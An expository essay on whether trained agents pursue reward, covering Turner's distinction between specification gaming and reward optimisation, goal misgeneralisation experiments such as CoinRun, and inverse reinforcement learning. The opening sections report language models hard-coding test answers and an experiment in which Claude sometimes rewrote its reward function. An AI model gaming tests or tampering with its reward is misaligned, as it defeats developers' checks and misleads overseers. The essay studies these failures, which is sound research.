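Language models often find unintended ways to earn reward, such as writing code that returns the exact answers a test checks for instead of solving the problem. Developers call this "reward hacking", and many readers have since taken it as evidence against Turner. He replies that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to satisfy whatever the developers are scoring. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner's claim was about reward optimisation, and he thinks almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

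As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on a series of tasks that gradually encouraged tampering. Claude then rewrote its reward function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general tendency to tamper. It is weaker evidence about whether systems choose ordinary actions because those actions bring reward, and Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for that reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward, might want something else that reward helps it get, or might be repeating a phrase from its training text. Redwood Research finds the evidence less favourable to Turner's view and reports signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking in some current models.

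Turner has dropped his original argument that an agent starts reinforcement learning without the concept of reward, so other values form first. A language model's pretraining text contains a great deal about reward, and training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. His test is whether a system chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

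Turner is right that using a reward in training does not, by definition, make reward the trained agent's aim. Gwern's counterexample also holds, since a model-free outer loop can produce an agent that follows reward. Turner's prediction that trained agents will rarely value reward above everything else remains open, and it can't be settled for all agents at once because they depend on reward in different ways.

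### Cutting off or reversing the reward

In a hypothetical example, developers train three agents on two-armed machines and then freeze them. On every machine, the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other arm does so with probability 0.2.

- The *display agent* plays machines whose good arm occasionally changes. A display shows it the reward from its last pull.
- The *lamp agent* plays the same machines without a display, but a lamp lights up over whichever arm is currently good.
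- The *blue-arm agent* plays machines whose good arm is always blue. Only the position of the blue arm varies. It has a display but doesn't need it.

All three earn a high return, and one could say of each that it pursues the reward. They respond differently if somebody interferes after training:

| Agent | Display stuck at 0 | Payouts reversed, display accurate | Display reversed, payouts unchanged |
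|---|---|---|---|
| Display agent | Alternates between arms | Finds the arm that now pays | Settles on the worse arm |
| Lamp agent | Follows the lamp | Follows the lamp to the worse arm | Follows the lamp |
| Blue-arm agent | Probably pulls blue | Probably pulls blue, now the worse arm | Probably pulls blue |

The entries for the display agent assume that it plays like the Bayesian agent on the swapping bandit, with a swap probability of 0.02. If its display sticks at 0 after a long run of rewards from the left arm, the agent switches to the right arm after the third zero. It then changes arms on every pull, because each new zero makes the other arm look better. Even if the arms still give their usual rewards, the agent now averages 0.5 per pull, the same as choosing at random.

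When the display is reversed, the worse arm shows a 1 with probability 0.8, as a good arm did in training. The agent therefore sees as many ones as before, but its actual payouts fall. If they averaged 0.7 per pull before, they now average 0.3.

The number on the display serves as evidence about which arm is good, and training determines whether a 1 counts for or against an arm. If the developers had reversed the display throughout training and still selected weights by the actual payouts, the agent would have learned to prefer the arm that shows 0. Its preference for the arm that shows 1 therefore doesn't establish that it wants ones on its display. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a network model of the mouse brain in which reward has a similar role. A reward in one of two places raised the estimated value of that place and lowered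 the estimated value of the other, although nothing had happened at the other place.

An agent's response to a missing reward also depends on what could happen in training. The display agent had often encountered rewards of 0. An agent trained on circles with a fixed goal has never encountered a 0 at a spot that gave a reward a minute earlier, so its training doesn't determine what it will do if the reward there is cut off.

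Many meta-learned agents resemble the display agent. *METTA* (2026) freezes its main parameters before testing but still feeds the last reward into the network at each step. In *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation* (2021), an adaptation network that learned without rewards performed poorly on simulated running tasks that differed in what they rewarded. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with infrequent rewards. Removing the last reward from the input made little difference when the agent was tested on recorded data, but made the agent substantially worse at adapting through its own exploration. Both studies also withheld the reward during training, so they don't show what an agent that had learned to rely on the reward would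 do without it.

A model that receives rewards doesn't necessarily use them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen language model its earlier attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks, each with its reward. The model did better than it did without any record of those attempts. It improved almost as much when they flipped the rewards, so that the worst attempts had the highest scores. Random rewards, or none, also made little difference. These experiments are the basis for the earlier finding that frozen language models learn from past attempts more as examples than by reinforcement.

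In a second experiment, six models saw a fixed set of attempts, which gave 360 combinations of model and problem. True rewards helped more than both random and flipped ones in only 14 of these. In one model, showing the attempts without rewards raised the share of answers that repeated one of them from 16 to 34 per cent. The rewards only slightly changed which attempts the model repeated. These models had not been meta-trained in a way that required them to adapt to reward, so the result doesn't apply to the bandit agents. But it does mean that one has to change the reward and observe the effect before saying that an agent follows it.

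The lamp agent fits a setting that *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, in which rewards are available in training but not afterwards. Many methods for this setting remove reward from the inner loop entirely. No-Reward Meta-Learning, for example, adapts its weights by gradient steps as MAML does, but replaces the observed reward with a learned estimate of how good each action was. Cutting off or reversing the reward in deployment does not affect such an agent, but altering the cues would. If the lamp lit up over the wrong arm, the lamp agent would go there. Saying that it pursues the reward can only mean that it pursues what the cues indicated about reward in training. Such an agent can also react faster than one that waits for rewards. Gwern notes that a network with an input showing which arm is rewarded could switch arms without a single unrewarded pull.

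The reward affects the blue-arm agent only during training, when it determines which outcome the weights will steer towards. The table has "probably" because long runs of zeros on the display were rare in training, so the agent didn't learn how to respond to them, but it wasn't trained to leave the blue arm either. Turner's picture of reward as something that shapes an agent during training and then has no further effect fits the blue-arm agent best, and Gwern's fits the display agent.

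More capable systems might also respond to the absence of reward. Redwood Research considers a system that cares only about reward in its current task and is deployed where there is none. How it would behave is ambiguous, but it could well act as if it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. Its behaviour would then continue to match the training reward, but for a different reason from the blue-arm agent's.

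### When every task has its own reward

In many classes of tasks, the reward function changes from one task to the next. One task rewards the agent for standing in the north of a circle, and another for standing in the south. An observer who saw only the first might conclude that the agent likes the north, and would then mispredict its behaviour in the second. If the agent has one utility function across all the tasks, the natural candidate is "whatever the current task rewards".

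This can be an ordinary utility function over histories, even if the agent never sees a reward. Write $G_e(h)$ for the return that environment $e$ assigns to a complete history $h$. The training objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_e p(e)\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, e)\,G_e(h) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\underbrace{\sum_e p(e \mid h)\,G_e(h)}_{u(h)}.$$

The second step uses Bayes's rule, and as before the posterior $p(e \mid h)$ doesn't depend on the policy. So $u$ is the same function in every task, though the behaviour it favours depends on the evidence in the history. Suppose half the circles reward the north and half the south, and a sign points to the rewarded side nine times in ten. If the sign points north and the agent doesn't observe its rewards, ten steps in the north have a utility of 9 and ten steps in the south a utility of 1. If the sign points south, these utilities are swapped. If the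 history includes accurate rewards, $u(h)$ is their sum.

Any policy maximises some utility function over histories, but an observer can write down the one based on the training reward from the training set-up before seeing the agent act, so its predictions can turn out to be wrong. Laskin and colleagues' work on algorithm distillation provides some evidence that agents trained on many tasks follow the reward of the current one. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) recounts that their networks improved in context on bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training. A fixed preference for the arms rewarded in training would have made them do worse. These networks learned by imitating a learning algorithm, so the result supports "whatever this task rewards" as a description of their behaviour but doesn't show that selection on reward produced that behaviour.

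The largest concession in Turner's essay concerns classes like these. If the training tasks range from solving mazes to writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own habits only in its own context, whereas thoughts about reward could be useful in all of them. He adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. "Maximise the reported number" and "do what this task is scored on" produce the same return as long as the reports are accurate, so an agent trained only on accurate reports could have learned either. The display agent's mistake with a reversed display is compatible with both, since the agent had no other way to tell which arm was good. Testing an agent that also had a reliable lamp would tell us more, particularly if it kept following the display when the lamp contradicted it.

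The training reward can't predict the behaviour of an agent that was trained without rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts standard meta-learning, which uses many tasks with known rewards, with unsupervised versions, which learn from interaction alone and receive rewards only at test time. It combines the two by training on a set of reward functions while also learning a model that doesn't depend on any of them. To predict what a fully unsupervised agent will do, an observer has to look at the reward it receives in deployment, and at whether it learned during training to work out which behaviour a new reward favours.

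## When does the training reward fail to predict behaviour?

The training reward predicts a frozen agent's behaviour well in environments drawn from the training class. Outside that class, the agent may lose its competence and get stuck or wander about. It may also stay competent but pursue a goal that matched the training reward only in training, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. This can do more damage than incompetence, because a capable agent can reach outcomes that an incompetent one would rarely reach by chance.

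### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put it in random places at test time, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

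Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and added a control with an invisible coin. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it had been hitting displaced coins by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

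The original agent might have been running to the end of the level, or it might have been heading for the wall there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had come to favour different things, and neither favoured the coin.

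Langosco and colleagues tried to separate this from lost competence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward and one in which it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of possible rewards and soon becomes intractable in larger worlds. Shah and colleagues instead count an agent as capable of a task if a little extra training or prompting would make it do the task well.

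### An agent that adapts and still goes wrong

Langosco and colleagues' networks had no memory, so they couldn't learn from a missing coin. Shah and colleagues describe a meta-learned agent that did no better despite having a memory. The agent, from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), has frozen weights. It moves through a simulated landscape with at least four coloured spheres, earning 1 for each sphere it visits in the correct order and losing 1 for each it visits out of order. The order changes from task to task, and nobody tells the agent what it is. In training, an expert bot that knows the order is often present and sometimes leaves partway through.

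The agent adapted in context by learning to follow the expert bot, remember the route and continue alone. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent navigated as well as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored far below a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties.

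### Why the outer loop can't choose

Going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward in every training level of CoinRun, so the reward did not favour one goal over the other. When goals tie, which one the agent learns depends on the *inductive biases* of the network and optimiser, their tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others, and partly on the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback.

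A near-tie can be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a true goal and a proxy that calls for the same behaviour in most training levels. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so

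$$\text{average shortfall in training} \le \alpha.$$

If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose the goals conflict in a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment, and pursuing the proxy reduces the return by more than $C$ in each. The policy's return in deployment then falls short of the best possible by more than $\beta C$. For example, if only one training level in 200 had a displaced coin, a policy could ignore the coin completely and still be within 1 per cent of the optimum. It could then fail in nearly every level of a deployment where all the coins had moved. The theorem makes no assumption about inductive biases, so it shows only that this can happen.

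Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal conflicted with a wrong one. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on in other tasks.

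One way to find the informative levels automatically is to use an adversary that looks for levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. The agent then trains on those levels more often. A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze falls far short whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so it gets more of those levels. If both the adversary and the training worked nearly perfectly, the resulting policy would be close to optimal under every distribution of the available levels. In the corner maze, every tested version of this method learned the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels were informative. But an adversary that can only replay levels it has already seen can't help if the informative ones never appear. In a more complex game, where the best possible score was hard to estimate, one version did worse than ordinary training.

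### Ties that a wider class leaves in place

Randomising the coin's position removes the correlation between the coin and the end of the level, but not a correlation between two features of the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Yellowness and line shape had always appeared together in training, so pursuing either had earned the same reward.

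The length of the training lifetimes also matters. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it, and shields protect it from monsters. Agents trained on lifetimes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around during training. When tested on lifetimes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on lifetimes of 100 steps had experienced the period without monsters, and they stopped collecting shields when they no longer needed them.

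Some ties between policies are hard to remove because the developers can't recognise the cases that would break them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to predict labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label in training is correct, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they predict different labels only where the engineer would be wrong.

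A class of training tasks varied enough to produce in-context adaptation rules out many fixed habits, because the reward keeps changing location. But an agent that pursues the reward can still earn the same training reward as one that follows whatever reliably indicates where the reward is. The agent among the spheres could rely on the bot in this way. Its developers suggested training with a wider range of bots, so that following a bot would earn reward only when that bot was a good guide.

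### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a tie doesn't tell us how training will resolve it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tried to predict the outcome from the training itself. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that had never appeared in training.

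Nothing in training had taught these agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

The researchers fitted scores, which are an ascribed utility, to some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

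The agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. The agent offered the yellow gem did the opposite, so it isn't safe to assume that networks prefer shape. Of the individual features, crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

Brown and Young predict the scores without observing the agent's choices by simulating training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where $\phi$ lists its features, $w$ holds the ten numbers, and $S$ determines how readily training changes the value of each feature. To a good approximation, each stage changes $w$ until the value of that stage's goal reaches a fixed level. Features that are easier to learn account for a larger share of the change.

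For example, suppose the fixed level is 5, every value starts at 0, and shape takes four fifths of each change. The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow Brown and Young's model:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

The red diamond already has a value of 1 when the second stage starts, because it is red. The second stage has to add only 4 more, with 3.2 going to the value of diamonds and 0.8 to the value of red. Nothing in the second stage lowers the value of crosses. The agent should therefore still prefer a red cross to a red diamond, although its latest training rewarded only the diamond.

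Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages, and was better at this than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. All the agents used the same architecture and training algorithm in the same kind of maze, with one training run each. They also learned a fixed goal in each stage, so the method might not work for agents that have to discover what the current task rewards.

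### The right goal with the wrong prior

A meta-learned agent can earn very little reward even though its goal hasn't changed. The Bayesian agent that kept losing on the alternating machine was maximising its expected return the whole time, but its prior excluded that machine.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's utility function may be unable to predict its choices after a change in the environment. In the paper's example, a medical system knows exactly how well each of two treatments works for its usual patients. If new patients also take a drug that alters their blood pressure, the system could favour either treatment, depending on its beliefs about what causes what.

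A small error in the prior does limited harm over a short lifetime. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under a correct prior $P$ and an incorrect prior $P'$. If each arm's average reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected totals over $H$ pulls differ by at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P'),$$

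where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of environments. If that difference is 0.001, the loss over 20 pulls is at most 0.8. Over 100 pulls the limit is 20, and over 1,000 it exceeds any possible loss and so gives no protection. The factor $H^2$ arises because a mistake can happen at any of the $H$ steps and can affect all the rewards that follow.

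With enough time, an agent can often correct a prior that gives its actual environment even a small probability. Suppose a lamp marks one of two arms for a whole lifetime. The good arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the bad arm with probability 0.2, and they never swap. In a small share of training lifetimes, the lamp marks the bad arm. If the agent follows the lamp, each unrewarded pull multiplies the odds that the lamp is wrong by 4, and each reward divides them by 4. It should switch once the odds pass 1:

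| Wrong lamps in training | Excess of failures over rewards needed to switch | Average pulls on a wrong lamp's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 17 |
| None | Never switches | No limit |

In the last row, a Bayesian agent that wants reward behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to follow the lamp.

Real networks may not follow the last row strictly, because training doesn't determine how they respond to histories that could not occur in training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Task-Aware Virtual Training* that agents which infer the task from context often struggle outside the training distribution. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in early work but strong generalisation in later systems. A network that generalises this well may have a broader implicit prior than its training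 class implies, as Wurgaft and colleagues found for networks that had not memorised their training tasks.

The agent among the spheres may have wanted reward but had a wrong prior about whether the bot knew the correct order. In training, the bot always knew it, so an agent that wanted reward could learn to trust the bot completely. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes two further tests. In one, the bot started correctly and then went wrong, and the agent kept following it. In the other, the bot showed a wrong route and left, and the agent repeated the route alone. The repetition could be explained by a belief that the bot had shown the correct order or by a goal of copying its route, but not by a goal of staying near the bot.

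Some of the failure may also come from a missing skill. The agent couldn't solve the task when no bot was present, so it had probably never learned to find the order by trial and error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent would have earned a higher reward by standing still than by following the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues' label, goal misgeneralisation, describes the behaviour reasonably well. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally, and it leaves open whether the agent had a different goal or a false belief about the bot.

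### A test that changes the stakes

One way to tell these explanations apart is to keep the agent's belief fixed and change the reward for acting on it. In the lamp example, the developers could train the agent on some lifetimes with a lamp that is always right, and others with no lamp but a visible penalty on each arm that is subtracted from the reward. Following the lamp and seeking reward would still score equally in training, because the lamp and the penalties never appear together.

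At test time, the developers combine them. The lamp is still right, but each pull of the lit arm now carries a penalty of 0.7, while the other arm has none. An agent that pursues reward and trusts the lamp should choose the unlit arm, because its expected reward is 0.2, compared with $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$ for the lit arm. An agent whose goal is to follow the lamp should accept the penalty. If the developers raise the penalty gradually and the agent switches arms at about 0.6, that is good evidence that it is pursuing reward. If the same agent keeps following a wrong lamp when there are no penalties, a false belief about the lamp is a better explanation than a goal of following it. An equivalent test with the spheres would first train the agent, in tasks without a bot, to learn that walking on certain ground reduces its reward. An expert bot would then cross that ground. An agent that pursues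 reward should take a detour to the same spheres, whereas one whose goal is to copy the route should walk straight across.

The agent might also fail this test for lack of competence, since a lamp with a price is a new combination. Developers could also check what the agent's critic predicts just before the agent follows the anti-expert into a penalty. A predicted reward suggests that the agent has a false belief, while a predicted penalty suggests that it has a different goal. But in CoinRun the agent walked straight past the place its critic valued most, so a prediction found in a network may not be the one that guides the agent's actions.

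## Does behaviour settle which utility function an agent has?

In the penalty test on the lamp, an observer uses a handful of choices to infer what an agent is pursuing. Even if the observer knew the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history, many different utility functions would still fit the agent, including one that is just a copy of the policy.

### A utility function for every policy

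Take any policy $\pi$ that involves no randomness, and define

$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take there,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ is certain to get a utility of 1, the highest possible, so $\pi$ maximises the expected value of $u_\pi$. Giving a point for each matching action wouldn't always work, because if the policy leads to an early end, an agent could deviate once, survive, and collect more points afterwards. For a policy that chooses at random, a constant utility works, because every policy maximises a constant.

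Rohin Shah used a construction like this in 2018 to criticise an argument that advanced AI will pursue goals. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea can lose money for ever. According to this coherence argument, an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it maximised expected utility, and so it will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches. Even the person who keeps paying to swap drinks maximises a utility function over histories that assigns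 the highest utility to histories full of swaps.

The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Making that connection requires a further assumption, such as a limit on what the utility can depend on. Suppose an agent keeps moving around a ring of three stations, although it could stay at any of them indefinitely. A utility function over histories trivially fits this behaviour. But if the reward can depend only on the current station, any difference between the stations would make it better to stay at the best one. The only reward that fits is therefore the same at all three, and it would fit staying put equally well. Under this restriction, the claim that the agent is maximising something other than a constant is not trivial, because the agent's behaviour shows it to be false.

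No single restriction on utility functions suits every agent. A commenter on the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three. Requiring the function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complex. Requiring it to depend only on the present state of the world would also exclude them, because people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that a human be able to understand it would exclude an AI that had somehow acquired the values of an octopus.

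These objections show that simplicity can't be part of the definition of a utility function, but it can still be a reason to prefer one description of an agent to another. Consider a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls and rewards of 0 or 1. Each pull adds one of four combinations of arm and reward to the history, so a policy must specify a choice for about 370 billion histories. The utility $u_\pi$ contains all of those choices. But one sentence is enough to say that an agent maximises its expected reward, given that the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, the bad arm does so with probability 0.2, and they swap with probability 0.02. That sentence determines every choice apart from ties, and a single clear-cut choice against it would be evidence that it is wrong.

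Some policies also have short descriptions that don't mention utility. "Always pull left" is shorter than any utility function that might describe such a network. A utility function is more useful when it predicts choices that the observer hasn't seen. For example, a utility based on reward gives a prediction for the penalty test, while a list of the agent's earlier choices doesn't. Brown and Young's scores for objects in a maze also predicted choices beyond those used to fit them.

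### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to its reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. In the basic version, the observer knows how the environment works, sees an optimal policy $\pi$, and looks for a reward that makes it optimal. Let the vector $R$ list the reward in each state, and let the matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. Ng and Russell proved that $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

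$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows $\pi$. The condition therefore means that the agent never gains by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy.

Setting $R = 0$ always satisfies this condition. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, no amount of observation can rule out an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does and just happens to behave this way. They also prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which policies are optimal. This is the same freedom of zero point and unit that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have. (Adding a constant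 is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long it goes on collecting rewards. An agent that loses 1 per step has a reason to finish early, and one that gains 1 per step has a reason to delay.)

There is more freedom if the reward can depend on the move from one state to the next. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied *potential-based shaping*, which gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ steps, nearly all the additions cancel:

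$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because the agent can't choose where it starts. The other term vanishes over an endless lifetime if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. In a task that ends, it vanishes if $\Phi$ is 0 at every end point. The shaped reward therefore ranks all policies as the original did. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of addition is safe for every reward and every environment.

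For example, suppose $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal on the circle and there is no discounting. The agent then gains a point for each step towards the goal and loses one for each step away. An agent that wants only to be at the goal would follow the same path as one that also gets these points, so an observer can't tell whether the agent values getting closer in itself. If the reward may depend only on the current state, as Amin and Singh assume, $\Phi$ must be the same everywhere and shaping only adds a constant.

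### Means and ends

The freedom is harmless when predicting the agent where its options stay the same, but it can be dangerous when someone extracts a reward from behaviour and then maximises it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Similarly, the trained agent always begins with the informative arm on the eleven-armed machine. Someone who took that choice at face value would conclude that the agent likes an arm that gives almost no reward.

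Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much harm the mistake can do. The "common state" gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an "instrumental" state with a reward of −1, which leads to a "terminal" state that gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the start. Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and a full cycle averages 100 steps, 98 of them in the common state. An agent that keeps cycling averages a reward of about 10 per step. Suppose an observer sees how readily the agent moves to the instrumental state and credits that state with a reward of 50. Since the agent can also stay there, a maximiser of the mistaken reward would do so for ever, getting 50 per step by the observer's measure but a true reward of −1.

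Shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts the bonus for a state when the agent leaves, and subtracts a little for staying if there is discounting, whereas the mistaken reward adds the bonus again at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can make this mistake. The method assumes that people compare two short sequences of events by the rewards within them, but people may also be considering what comes next. If they are, and if the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, the method treats the long-run value of each state as its reward.

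### Allowing for mistakes

So far the observer has known that the agent behaves optimally. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity is much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into policies and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair fits the agent if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because the planner might ignore its input and always produce $\pi$.

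The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, as AIXI does for environments. Applying $p$ to $R$ yields the policy, so a pair can't be much simpler than the policy it explains. At least three absurd pairs come close to that limit, because a short program can build them from the policy:

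| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |

The second pair is essentially the trivial utility function again. A description that people would find reasonable, in which an agent wants certain things and makes certain mistakes, is probably more complex than any of these. It has to specify which actions are mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information. For every reasonable pair there is an opposite one of about the same complexity, in which the agent wants the opposite things and plans as if its wants were reversed. These comparisons depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct description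 is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a notion that nobody has yet made precise.

The Bayesian agent that kept losing on the alternating machine shows how natural an opposite description can look. An observer who saw the agent play only that machine could describe it as a reward maximiser with the wrong prior or, more simply, as a flawless reward minimiser. Seeing the agent do well on swapping bandits would refute the simpler description, but it would not rule out a minimiser with an equally flawed planner that works in reverse, because that description fits the same policy everywhere as the maximiser with the wrong prior.

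If two descriptions agree about every choice in every environment, either predicts the agent equally well. The difference between them matters to Armstrong and Mindermann because they have in mind a machine that infers what a person wants and then tries to provide it. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine that maximises any one of the rewards that fit the person's behaviour might do at least half the maximum possible damage. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a machine needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't provide.

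An observer of a trained agent also knows that the outer loop selected its weights for high return, which their argument leaves out. This is a good reason to describe the agent as a competent maximiser of return within the training class, even if a stranger description is shorter. It doesn't settle which of the agent's choices outside that class are mistakes, for example whether the agent that followed the anti-expert was making one.

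### Choosing the environments

Even when an agent is optimal, its behaviour in a single environment is usually consistent with several quite different rewards. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can eliminate most of this ambiguity by observing the agent in more than one environment. If the experimenter can freely choose the probabilities of what follows each action, they can recover everything about a non-constant reward on states except its zero point and unit. The number of environments required is small and grows only logarithmically.

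The holiday example shows why so few are enough. Suppose we know that someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and we want to know where Bangkok falls between them. We build an environment in which one action leads to Bangkok for certain and the other leads to Cardiff with probability $q$ and otherwise to Amsterdam. If they choose Bangkok when $q$ is 1/2, its utility is at least halfway up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We then set $q$ to the middle of the remaining range and repeat. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices locate Bangkok's utility to within a thousandth of the scale.

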